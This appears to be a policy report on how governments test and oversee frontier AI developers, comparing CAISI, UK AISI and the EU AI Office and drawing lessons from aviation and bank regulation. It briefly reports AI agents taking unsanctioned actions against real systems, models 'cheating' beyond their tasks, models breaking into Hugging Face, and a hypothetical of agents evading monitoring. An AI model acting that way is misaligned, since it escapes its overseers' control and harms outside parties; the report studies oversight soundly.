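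In June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who said that CAISI was still testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing. In November the Associated Press reported that publication had not resumed. The halt may not have covered everything, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026. But outsiders have lost a source of test results for American models that didn't come from the developer.

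Published comparisons of CAISI's budget with UK AISI's don't agree. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, and the Associated Press at about eight times. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, sets £66 million against $10 million, which comes to nearly nine times. The authors make different choices about two things:

- *A loan.* Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years, which brings this year's money to $15 million.
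- *The British year.* UK AISI's budget was £66 million in 2025/26 but £60 million in 2026/27, before the new money.

Hürriyet Daily News converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the possible ratios are:

| UK AISI budget | CAISI without the loan ($10 million) | CAISI with the loan ($15 million) |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million ($89 million) | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| £60 million ($81 million) | 8.1 | 5.4 |

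Transformer's figure matches the top right of the table, and the Associated Press's figure matches the bottom left. The fairest ratio for comparing what the two bodies can spend this year is 5.4, because CAISI can use the loan. Since the loan runs out, 8.1 is better for comparing the funding they can count on. If Britain spread its extra £120 million evenly over four years, UK AISI would have £90 million a year, about twelve times CAISI's regular budget.

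According to Transformer, UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. This gap is smaller than the funding gap, probably because UK AISI spends more on computing and outside research.

### The EU AI Office has the powers but few people

The AI Office can require a developer to hand over test results or the model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) wrote in May that the unit responsible for the riskiest models was small and that even fewer independent evaluators were qualified to help it. He cited a report by the organization Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

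With so few people, the office has to choose whom to examine. The Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in companies that signed the Code of Practice and send more requests for information to those that didn't. This saves effort, but it makes checks less likely for most of the leading developers, and signing the Code isn't evidence that a company's claims about a model are true. Christoph suggested asking every signatory early to show how it was meeting its commitments, so that officials would have a baseline before anything went wrong.

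He compared the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. That team opened its first case against a platform within months but imposed no fines in its first year. At a similar pace, the AI Office would make few binding decisions before late 2027.

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help the office (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The experts advise on systemic risks and test methods. The Commission also called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves AI.

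Most of the panel's 60 members work at universities and other institutions, so they can tell the office what to look for but can't replace full-time testers. Some also have ties to private evaluators, including Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Members have to declare their interests. Excluding everyone with such experience would make the panel much weaker.

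### What public testers have found

UK AISI's most visible results are methods of bypassing AI models' safeguards. OpenAI published the institute's successful ten-hour attack on GPT-5.3-Codex the day it released the model, so the finding evidently didn't stop the release. Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found.

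Government testing has probably made the most practical difference by telling developers about specific weaknesses before release, so they can fix them. But UK AISI can't order a better fix if the developer's is too weak. CAISI's absence from the lists is weak evidence about its ability, since it may pass on sensitive findings privately.

During its own tests, UK AISI also recorded nineteen occasions, across ten runs, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. This isn't a failure rate, because the ten runs may be only those in which something went wrong. The institute has published research on what it calls "cheating", when a model goes beyond its task or breaks the rules it was given. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that the institute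 suggested cheating could become harder to detect as models become more capable.

These results cast doubt on companies' test scores in general, because a score usually records only whether the model finished the task. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check whether an agent had booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake along the way. The results also show that public testing has its own risks, because an institute whose test agent attacks a real company has caused the kind of harm it was set up to prevent.

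The US government's testers seem to have had little influence on its strongest action against a model this year. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. CAISI had apparently tested the technology a few days earlier. Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among the president's advisers. It also describes CAISI as peripheral to the administration's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. Officials may have used CAISI's results without saying so, but nothing public shows that they did.

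UK AISI has closer links to the officials who can use its results. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, two ministers warned companies that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). The letter is only suggestive evidence of the institute's influence, because Anthropic's announcement might have been enough to prompt it.

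| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with an acting director; borrows specialists from other agencies | A small unit for the riskiest models, plus 60 outside advisers |
| Annual budget | £60 million (about $81 million), before the £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | Inadequate for its duties, according to Pour Demain |
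| Access to models | Voluntary, and exposed to US government requests | Voluntary | Compulsory if the office asks |
| Legal authority over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and test models; the Commission can impose fines and recalls |
| Published findings | Its own research, and results in companies' system cards | Mostly halted since June 2026 | Testing powers date only from August 2026 |
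| Effect on decisions | Developers may fix what it finds; advises British security officials | Little visible effect on White House decisions | Could lead to binding orders |

### How many testers a government needs

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, to see why officials audit some industries and private firms audit others. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in writing the rules, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only oversees the auditors. Officials tended to do more of the work where an accident could badly harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, information was sensitive, or a few firms dominated the market.

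Frontier AI fits most of that description. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments run the tests for the most critical risks themselves, especially tests that need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave standard benchmarks, audits of company governance and most security audits to private firms under public oversight.

They also estimated how many people this would take. For each industry, they counted the audit staff at the public body and scaled the number to the size of the American advanced AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. Some of their figures are:

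| Industry | Audit staff at the public body | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude from the first three industries, which rank highest for risk and market concentration, that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of audit staff.

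Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling is crude. The largest figure comes from multiplying forty people by between 31 and 50. The power grid has a higher scaled figure than medical devices, even though it has fewer than 30 auditors and medical devices have 1,200. The figures also grow with revenue, so if the AI industry's revenue reached $100 billion, the aviation figure would rise to between 2,400 and 3,600, even if the number of developers and models stayed the same. Stein and colleagues didn't measure how well the nine regimes work, so their figures reflect how many people governments have chosen to employ, which may not be enough.

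Estimating the workload gives a rough check on staffing numbers. Stein and colleagues assume that investigating a single threat can take up to twelve auditors. If a government tested twenty models a year for five threats each, and each threat took twelve people four weeks, the work would total 4,800 person-weeks, or about 100 full-time staff. The government would also need managers, security specialists and people to check private auditors. A total in the low hundreds, such as Pour Demain's 160, therefore seems reasonable for the US or the EU, but thousands would be hard to justify.

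### Objections to public testing

**Cost.** Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored a bill to give CAISI $20 million a year, but he told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million, FedScoop reports. That would be plausible for a body of the size just estimated. If each tester costs $250,000 a year including overheads, 200 of them cost $50 million, leaving $50 million for computing power. The $100 million total is 0.4% of the $25 billion that Stein and colleagues used as the industry's size. The companies could pay part of it through fees, as they will for New York's new office.

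A leading testing institute has warned that cheaper evaluations may underestimate what AI models can do and so distort decisions about releasing them, the regulatory news service MLex reported in August 2026.

**Recruitment.** At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged that the government pays less than the private sector and proposed bringing in experts for limited "tours of duty". NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also lists guest-researcher posts and collaborations with non-profit groups. The quality of CAISI's staff suggests that some very good people will accept government pay. But the Associated Press reports departures, and candidates who saw a director lose his job after four days may hesitate to apply.

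Public bodies can test quickly once they have a model. UK AISI, for example, spent ten hours testing GPT-5.3-Codex. Getting access can take much longer, particularly in the EU, where the AI Office normally has to ask for documents first and may hold a structured dialogue with the company before requesting the model. By then, the developer could have released a successor. Voluntary early access is faster for as long as developers offer it, so the office should keep such arrangements and hold its legal powers in reserve.

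**Political interference** is the most serious objection, and CAISI's experience supports it. The Associated Press reports that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Obernolte's bill would write CAISI's role into law and make CAISI harder to abolish. But it would protect the findings only if it also required CAISI to publish them, perhaps after a fixed delay for security fixes.

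Private evaluators are less vulnerable to pressure from a president than public ones, but more vulnerable to pressure from developers, who can limit their access or stop using them. A government that uses both kinds has some protection, because it's harder to silence both at the same time.

**Duplication.** Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the same Associated Press article what role is left for government testers if companies are also encouraged to hire outside evaluators. Some repetition is useful. The false pollution reports in Gujarat came to light because a second party took the same measurements. Government testers can also use secret information, for example to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Where a private firm can run a standard benchmark just as well, the government should let it and repeat only a sample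 of the tests.

### What governments can borrow

Most governments have no team that could test a frontier model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* covers twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Among these, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on what it finds. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, can sue the developers but have nobody to test the models.

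Such governments can hire evaluators under contract. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts, with terms agreed in advance so that they can start quickly. A contractor has expertise but no right of access, so if the developer refuses to cooperate, the contractor can test only the publicly sold product. Those tests can't establish whether the company's internal test results are accurate.

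Governments can also use other testers' results. UK AISI and CAISI have an agreement to share research and model testing, and anyone can read what they publish. Using another body's results costs almost nothing, but a government that does so has to accept that body's choice of model version, methods and effort. If UK AISI reports that it found no way past a safeguard in ten hours, a state official can't order it to try for a hundred. A state lawyer also can't count on getting the raw data for a lawsuit, since the testers may have promised the developer confidentiality.

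Joint testing gives smaller countries more influence. Christoph describes an international network, whose members include the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea, that is developing shared methods for evaluating AI. A smaller country that takes part in a test can see how the testers reached a result, train its own staff, and ask for tests that matter at home, such as whether a model's safeguards work as well in its own language as in English.

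These arrangements can all fail at once if access depends on one government. In September 2026, a country that relied on UK AISI's results also depended on a White House decision that it had no say in.

*Open-weight* models are an exception because anyone can download their weights. A government with skilled staff and enough computing power can test them without anyone's permission. Stein and colleagues recommend developing tests on open models and then using them on closed ones. Even five or six people in a small country or an American state could practise on open models, repeat parts of a borrowed test on the public version of a closed model, and judge whether a contractor had done a thorough job. They still couldn't examine models that a developer uses only internally, such as those that broke into Hugging Face, unless a law required the developer to give them access.

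## Relying on the regulated companies' expertise

Even a government with several hundred testers would leave most safety work to AI developers, who build the models and work with them every day. Legislators in some industries have chosen this arrangement because firms understood the risks better than officials did, and food, aviation and bank regulators have all tried it.

### Why let firms write their own plans

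In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compare three ways of regulating a hazard. A regulator can prescribe equipment, such as a particular filter for a factory chimney. It can set a limit on the chimney's emissions and let the factory decide how to meet it. Or it can make the factory study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan. Coglianese and Lazer call the third approach *management-based regulation*.

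Prescribing equipment works when firms are alike and their technology is stable, and setting limits works when officials can easily measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer recommend the management-based approach when neither is true, as with bacteria in meat. Inspectors can't see or smell bacteria, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left, and plants differ widely. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore ordered meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could be controlled, set their own limit for each one and keep records.

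Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. The few developers use broadly similar methods, but the technology changes so fast that a prescribed safeguard could soon be obsolete. Catastrophic harm is also too rare to measure. The safety frameworks that American states require are much like the meat plants' plans.

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show why firms won't necessarily plan honestly. A firm pays a cost, C, to study its risks before it knows M, the amount it will gain or lose by acting on the results. Without regulation, it does the study only if it expects M to exceed C, and acts on the results only if M turns out to be positive.

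A firm might consider a $60,000 study that has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the study is worthwhile. But if the study also has a 10% chance of uncovering a hazard that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the firm faces an expected loss of $100,000, even before the cost of the study, and does better not to run it.

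A law that only makes firms follow their own plans can discourage them from planning. For example, an AI developer has a reason to test lightly if its framework commits it to expensive safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability. The regulator also has to require firms to study their risks, and be able to tell a serious study from a token one.

A firm needs less supervision where its interests match the public's. Massachusetts makes factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because using fewer chemicals often saves money. An AI developer similarly has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its model weights, but it has much less reason to delay a profitable release.

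### "Trust but verify"

California's approach to AI rests on similar reasoning. *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the developers' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, since legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed.

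Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, list the assumptions behind a similar proposal. They assume that:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and many safety practices are still new
- developers are best placed to invent better practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators lack expertise and information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules
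- developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires.

From these assumptions, they conclude that governments should begin mainly with general principles, have regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up their own expertise. The rules should probably become more specific over time. They do not recommend a law that adopts the principles without the oversight.

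The assumption about judging practices is the weakest. Judging a plan is often easier than writing one, but it still requires understanding the subject. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but in 2002 Congress's audit office found that they could generally check only whether a plant was following its plan. Few of them knew enough about bacteria to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years.

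By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates fish processors, made too few visits. Its inspectors came once a year, and about half the time the production line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors' plans still didn't comply. The early figures from both programmes show that a regulator can have daily access to a firm and still be unable to judge its methods, but they don't show that food became less safe.

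### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Under the arrangement in force since 2009, Boeing chose these employees itself.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot, based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed didn't know this. They agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software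 on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, spread across separate groups of officials. The FAA was too little involved to judge Boeing's assessment of the software independently. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) described a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session but didn't tell the FAA.

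The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure while doing the FAA's work.

None of this proves that delegation is always a mistake. American airlines became extremely safe during the decades when the FAA relied on it, and a special committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the system sound overall. Congress kept it too, but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Among other changes, the Act:

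- had the FAA approve the individual employees whom a manufacturer chooses to act for it
- restricted the delegation of decisions about new, safety-critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions behind them
- made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that move the controls without the pilot
- penalized supervisors who interfere with employees doing the FAA's work, and protected whistleblowers at manufacturers
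- extended to certification staff a two-year limit on representing a company they had overseen.

Most of these changes give the FAA more information or protect the people who have it. They would help only if the FAA also had engineers who could understand what the manufacturers disclosed.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II let banks estimate how likely each borrower was to default using their own models, if supervisors had approved them. The lower the estimate, the less capital a bank needed.

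In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested these estimates in Germany, where large banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. Two banks could lend to the same company and estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, but only one bank's estimate affected the capital it needed. For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. If one bank put the risk at 1%, the bank that gained from a low figure would put it at 0.71% to 0.78%.

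The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. If supervisors had used the actual rates, the required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. In a 2015 draft, Behn, Haselmann and Vig put the error at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is large compared with the median estimate of 0.38%.

It isn't clear that anyone lied. A bank's estimate for an existing loan didn't change significantly when the loan moved to the new system, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered the figures. The error was largest for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues suggest that the new incentives made the models less accurate, perhaps because banks no longer had a reason to include bad news that was hard to document. But the banks charged higher interest on these loans, so they probably knew the loans were risky. The underestimates were worst at banks that were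 short of capital, and the gap between required capital and actual losses was widest where the rules gave banks the most discretion.

Supervisors had approved the models behind all these estimates. Many banks had more than a hundred models, with thousands of parameters, and a supervisor reading the documentation had little chance of spotting a modest bias in one direction. Researchers found the bias by comparing the estimates with actual defaults and with other banks' estimates. Regulators have since agreed that a bank's own models may not reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it must hold, below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives.

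An AI regulator could also learn from the interest rates banks set, which revealed what they believed about borrowers because the banks' own money was at stake. If an AI company tells customers that its model can work unattended for days but tells a regulator that the model lacks long-range autonomy, the regulator should ask which statement the company acts on.

### Examiners who alternate and examiners who stay

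State-chartered banks in the United States have both a state and a federal supervisor. After a 1994 law intended to reduce paperwork, the two began taking turns examining many of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Because a bank couldn't choose which supervisor came next, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) could compare how state and federal examiners rated the same bank under the same rules.

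Federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating, and state examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The difference was greatest in ratings of management quality, which depend most on the examiner's judgment. More banks failed in states where the gap between examiners was wider, and a bank whose federal and state ratings differed widely was more likely to fail later.

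State examiners were more lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy, with local unemployment having the largest effect. A shortage of money and skilled staff also contributed. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

State regulators complained that two of the study's four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* That is a reason for caution, since the results reflected well on the Federal Reserve's own examiners. But differences between banks can't easily explain the gap, because the rotation was fixed, and bank failures are a measure that doesn't depend on the examiners' opinions. A more important limitation is that only banks in good condition took part in the rotation, and most were small.

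Examiners work inside the largest banks all year. The evidence about them is thinner and mixed. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Its staff told him that examiners stationed at banks often deferred to the bankers, partly because they needed the bankers' cooperation to get information. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London while some 65 federal examiners were stationed at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had adopted a new risk model that halved the reported risk of the unit responsible. The regulator had received notice of the change but didn't look into it at the time.

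By contrast, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) that close supervision can reduce risk. Supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district. Those banks held safer loans than similar banks elsewhere that received less attention, and they didn't grow more slowly. The study measured hours of supervision, not the effect of having an office in the bank. Still, the mixed evidence suggests that working inside the company isn't enough for embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, who must also be able to challenge the company's methods without losing access to its information.

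### How AI regulators depend on developers

AI regulators depend on developers at nearly every stage. The companies choose the capability thresholds and tests, and they write the often vague safety frameworks that states judge them by. A bank at least had to use its model to estimate a probability, which officials could later compare with actual defaults, but an AI company can report that it judged a risk acceptable without making any prediction that could turn out wrong.

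Most outside testers also need the developer to give them a model, and some use computing credit from the developer. A company can limit a test without refusing it, for instance by allowing few attempts or supplying the model only a week before release.

Developers also help to write the standards. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, but developers met them in workshops that most other participants did not attend. California's working groups on auditors will include companies' engineers. These engineers know which tests are feasible, so leaving them out would be unwise. But they also know which requirements would be expensive for their employer, and the other members may not be able to tell a technical objection from a commercial one.

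Finally, the same people move between companies, government and the research groups that advise it, as several contributors to the Carnegie report have done. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, had helped lead the earlier report that first proposed California's approach, and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which mentions the government's "dearth of technical expertise". He then joined the White House science office, and is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the Carnegie writers, moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

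The Carnegie report discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that they influenced what anyone wrote. Chen's move gave a state office some of the expertise it needs. But if most people who understand frontier AI have worked for a developer or may soon work for one, a government will struggle to find advisers with no stake in the outcome.

### Dependence is different from capture

A regulator depends on a company's knowledge when it can't reach a conclusion without the company's help. *Capture* means the regulator serves the company's interest instead of the public's. Either can lead to the same lenient decision, but they need different remedies.

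The meat inspectors depended on the companies because they couldn't judge a plan for controlling bacteria themselves. This doesn't imply that they favoured the meat industry, and stricter rules about their future jobs wouldn't have given them the knowledge of microbiology they needed. The FAA managers had the knowledge they needed but overruled their own engineers. That decision looks more like capture, although a manager may sincerely believe that a company's engineers are right and the agency's are wrong. Hiring more engineers wouldn't help much if managers kept overruling them.

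The state bank examiners fit neither description very well. They were short of staff, but also seem to have worried about what strict ratings would do to local jobs. An AI regulator could easily have the same worry. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and their employees pay California taxes, so the state has an interest in their success even without bribes or job offers. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that this interest doesn't always prevent action.

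Dependence on companies' expertise can also make capture easier. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a captured inspector can use vague rules to favour the firm. Dependence also makes capture harder for outsiders to notice, because a decision based on the company's explanation looks the same whether the official was misled or didn't want to know.

### What to change

**Companies should have to justify their claims with results that others can reproduce.** A developer that says its model lacks a dangerous ability should have to keep the version it tested, the instructions and software tools it used, the number of attempts and the raw results. Its filing should include any results that contradict the claim, because Boeing had evidence from its own simulator that contradicted its assumption about pilots.

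Where possible, the claim should include a prediction, since comparing predictions with outcomes revealed the flaws in the German banks' models. For example, a developer might state that its agents take an unauthorized action in no more than one of every 10,000 internal tasks. If the agents carried out a million tasks in the next quarter, the logs should show about 100 such actions at most. If the logs showed 300, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and the developer would have to account for the error. This check works only if the logs are complete, and it can't test predictions about events as rare as a catastrophe.

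**Regulators should use some tests that the company hasn't seen.** Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found signs that banks tidied up their accounts as a visit from the stricter federal examiners approached. An AI developer that knows the test questions can similarly train a model to handle them without making it any safer in general. Regulators therefore need to keep these tests private and replace questions after using them. If the tests run on the developer's computers, its staff may be able to read them, so the regulator also needs secure computers of its own or a way to prevent the company from keeping the questions.

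Secret tests can be unfair, because a company can't easily challenge a result when it doesn't know the question. The regulator could release the questions to the company after the test, but would then have to write new ones. It could also publish what the tests cover and keep only the individual questions secret.

**An AI regulator should rotate its evaluators, but it should not alternate strict ones with lenient ones.** New evaluators may notice what their predecessors had come to accept, and they have had less time to grow close to the company. In the bank study, when banks moved from simultaneous federal and state supervision to alternating examinations, supervision became more lenient than it would have been with the tougher regulator there every time. Evaluators should have similar training and apply the same standard, and the regulator should compare the verdicts of different teams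 to find out who is unusually lenient.

Replacing only part of a team at a time preserves its knowledge of the developer's systems. If two members of a team of six leave each year, everyone stays for three years and the team always has four people who know the company.

Any limits on job moves between regulators and companies should be narrow, because the evidence for them is weaker than for the other changes. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found no sign that hopes of a job made bank examiners lenient, and David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. Banks may have wanted to hire people who understood the tougher rules, in which case examiners improved their job prospects through expertise rather than leniency.

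But there are far fewer frontier developers than banks, so AI evaluators may know which company is likely to offer them their next job. A ban on working for any developer would deter many of the people a government needs, including those on short secondments from industry. A better rule would stop evaluators from assessing a recent employer, and from joining a company within a year or two of assessing it. They could still work for its competitors. The FAA's two-year limit is similarly narrow, because it applies only to representing companies the official had overseen.

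Evaluators should be paid from a levy instead of fees that a client can withdraw. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported much more honestly when a central fund paid them and the factory couldn't replace them, though other changes contributed. New York's new AI office will also collect money from all large developers. The Boeing case is a warning about the alternative, because the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA depended on the company for pay and promotion.

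A levy protects evaluators only if a company can't choose which regulator to pay. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, paid fees that made up more than a tenth of the federal Office of Thrift Supervision's income. The bank could have changed its charter and paid a different regulator instead. It failed in 2008, and a congressional investigation blamed delays caused partly by conflict between that office and the agency that insured the bank's deposits. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory, and a regulator's budget should not depend on how many companies prefer it.

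**The regulator should employ enough experts to challenge the company's method.** All the other changes depend on this one, because someone has to write the secret tests, rerun the company's results and recognize when a prediction is too vague to fail. The number of staff matters less than whether some of them can judge the company's method. The Department of Agriculture had thousands of inspectors and the regulator at JPMorgan Chase had dozens, but in both cases the important question was whether the firm's method was sound.

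In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, California would have needed a few people who could explain whether OpenAI's proxy tests measured long-range autonomy, design a better test and defend it against objections from the company's engineers. They could have come from a developer, a university or another government, as long as their jobs didn't depend on OpenAI's approval.

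## How to combine the instruments

Even a regulator whose experts can challenge a company's methods can't examine everything the company does. Compute reports, disclosures, private audits and incident reports are useful partly because they help officials decide where to send those experts.

### What each instrument supplies to the next

Suppose a developer notifies a regulator that a model it uses only internally has passed the compute threshold. The regulator might not otherwise have known the model existed. The regulator then requires a safety report, in which the developer claims that the model's agents have never got around the developer's monitoring. Officials now have a definite statement to check, and the developer is legally answerable for it.

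A private auditor checks this claim and dozens of others in the report, which the agency doesn't have time to do itself. The agency's testers then repeat a randomly chosen part of the audit. If their results match the auditor's, the agency has some reason to trust the rest of the audit. If the results differ, the agency should re-examine everything that auditor has signed, including its work for other clients.

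Random checks are bad at finding a single rare failure, so the agency also needs tips. Suppose an engineer reports that her team switched off the monitoring for two weeks in March. The agency can then demand the records for those two weeks, which a random sample would probably have missed. A report from an organization whose systems the AI agents had entered would help in the same way.

Later checks can also improve the earlier steps. If a model passes its audit and then causes an incident, the agency can add a test for whatever the auditor missed. If testers find a dangerous model below the compute threshold, legislators have a reason to lower the threshold or add another trigger.

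Research on financial disclosure gives some support to the idea that these instruments depend on one another. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two studies. In 2013 Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz found that mandatory reporting under international accounting standards brought benefits mainly in places that had also strengthened enforcement. In 2019 Colleen Honigsberg, one of Guha's co-authors, found that disclosure by hedge funds brought benefits without enforcement, but those funds have sophisticated customers.

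Guha and colleagues point out that professional analysts read American companies' financial filings, and their work helps turn technical detail into a share price that anyone can understand. Shareholders with plenty of money can also sue over a misleading statement. AI safety reports have few such readers. Groups such as the Midas Project do some of the analysts' work for AI, but they can work only with what companies publish.

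### Where the instruments conflict

Adding instruments doesn't always improve oversight. Guha and colleagues, who examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, warn that proposals for regulating AI often have goals that can't all be met. Protecting privacy, for example, can make it harder to reduce discrimination. In New York's hiring audits, auditors couldn't compare groups properly when they didn't know applicants' race or sex.

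They also argue that registration may give the government more information but undermine independent evaluation. For example, a law that penalized anyone who used an unregistered model might penalize a researcher who was testing it. Licensing may protect established companies from competition, and audits are effective but expensive. If a full audit cost $10 million, it would take 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 2% for a company with $500 million.

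Publishing a test lets outsiders judge it, but it also lets developers train their models to pass it. A regulator can measure the effect by using both published and secret questions. If a model refuses 98% of the dangerous requests in a published test but only 80% of new requests of the same kind and difficulty, the published score overstates the safeguard by 18 percentage points. The regulator should then rely on the lower figure.

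**Certificates and liability.** Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) often want to protect certified companies from lawsuits. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, by Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, lists this protection among the possible incentives for developers to take part. It would attract companies to a voluntary scheme, but would also make a lenient certificate more valuable. If a developer expects a model to cost it $200 million in lawsuits, complete protection is worth $200 million, on top of anything the company gains by releasing the model early. The honesty condition then requires heavier fines or better checks. People injured by a mistakenly certified model would also be left without compensation.

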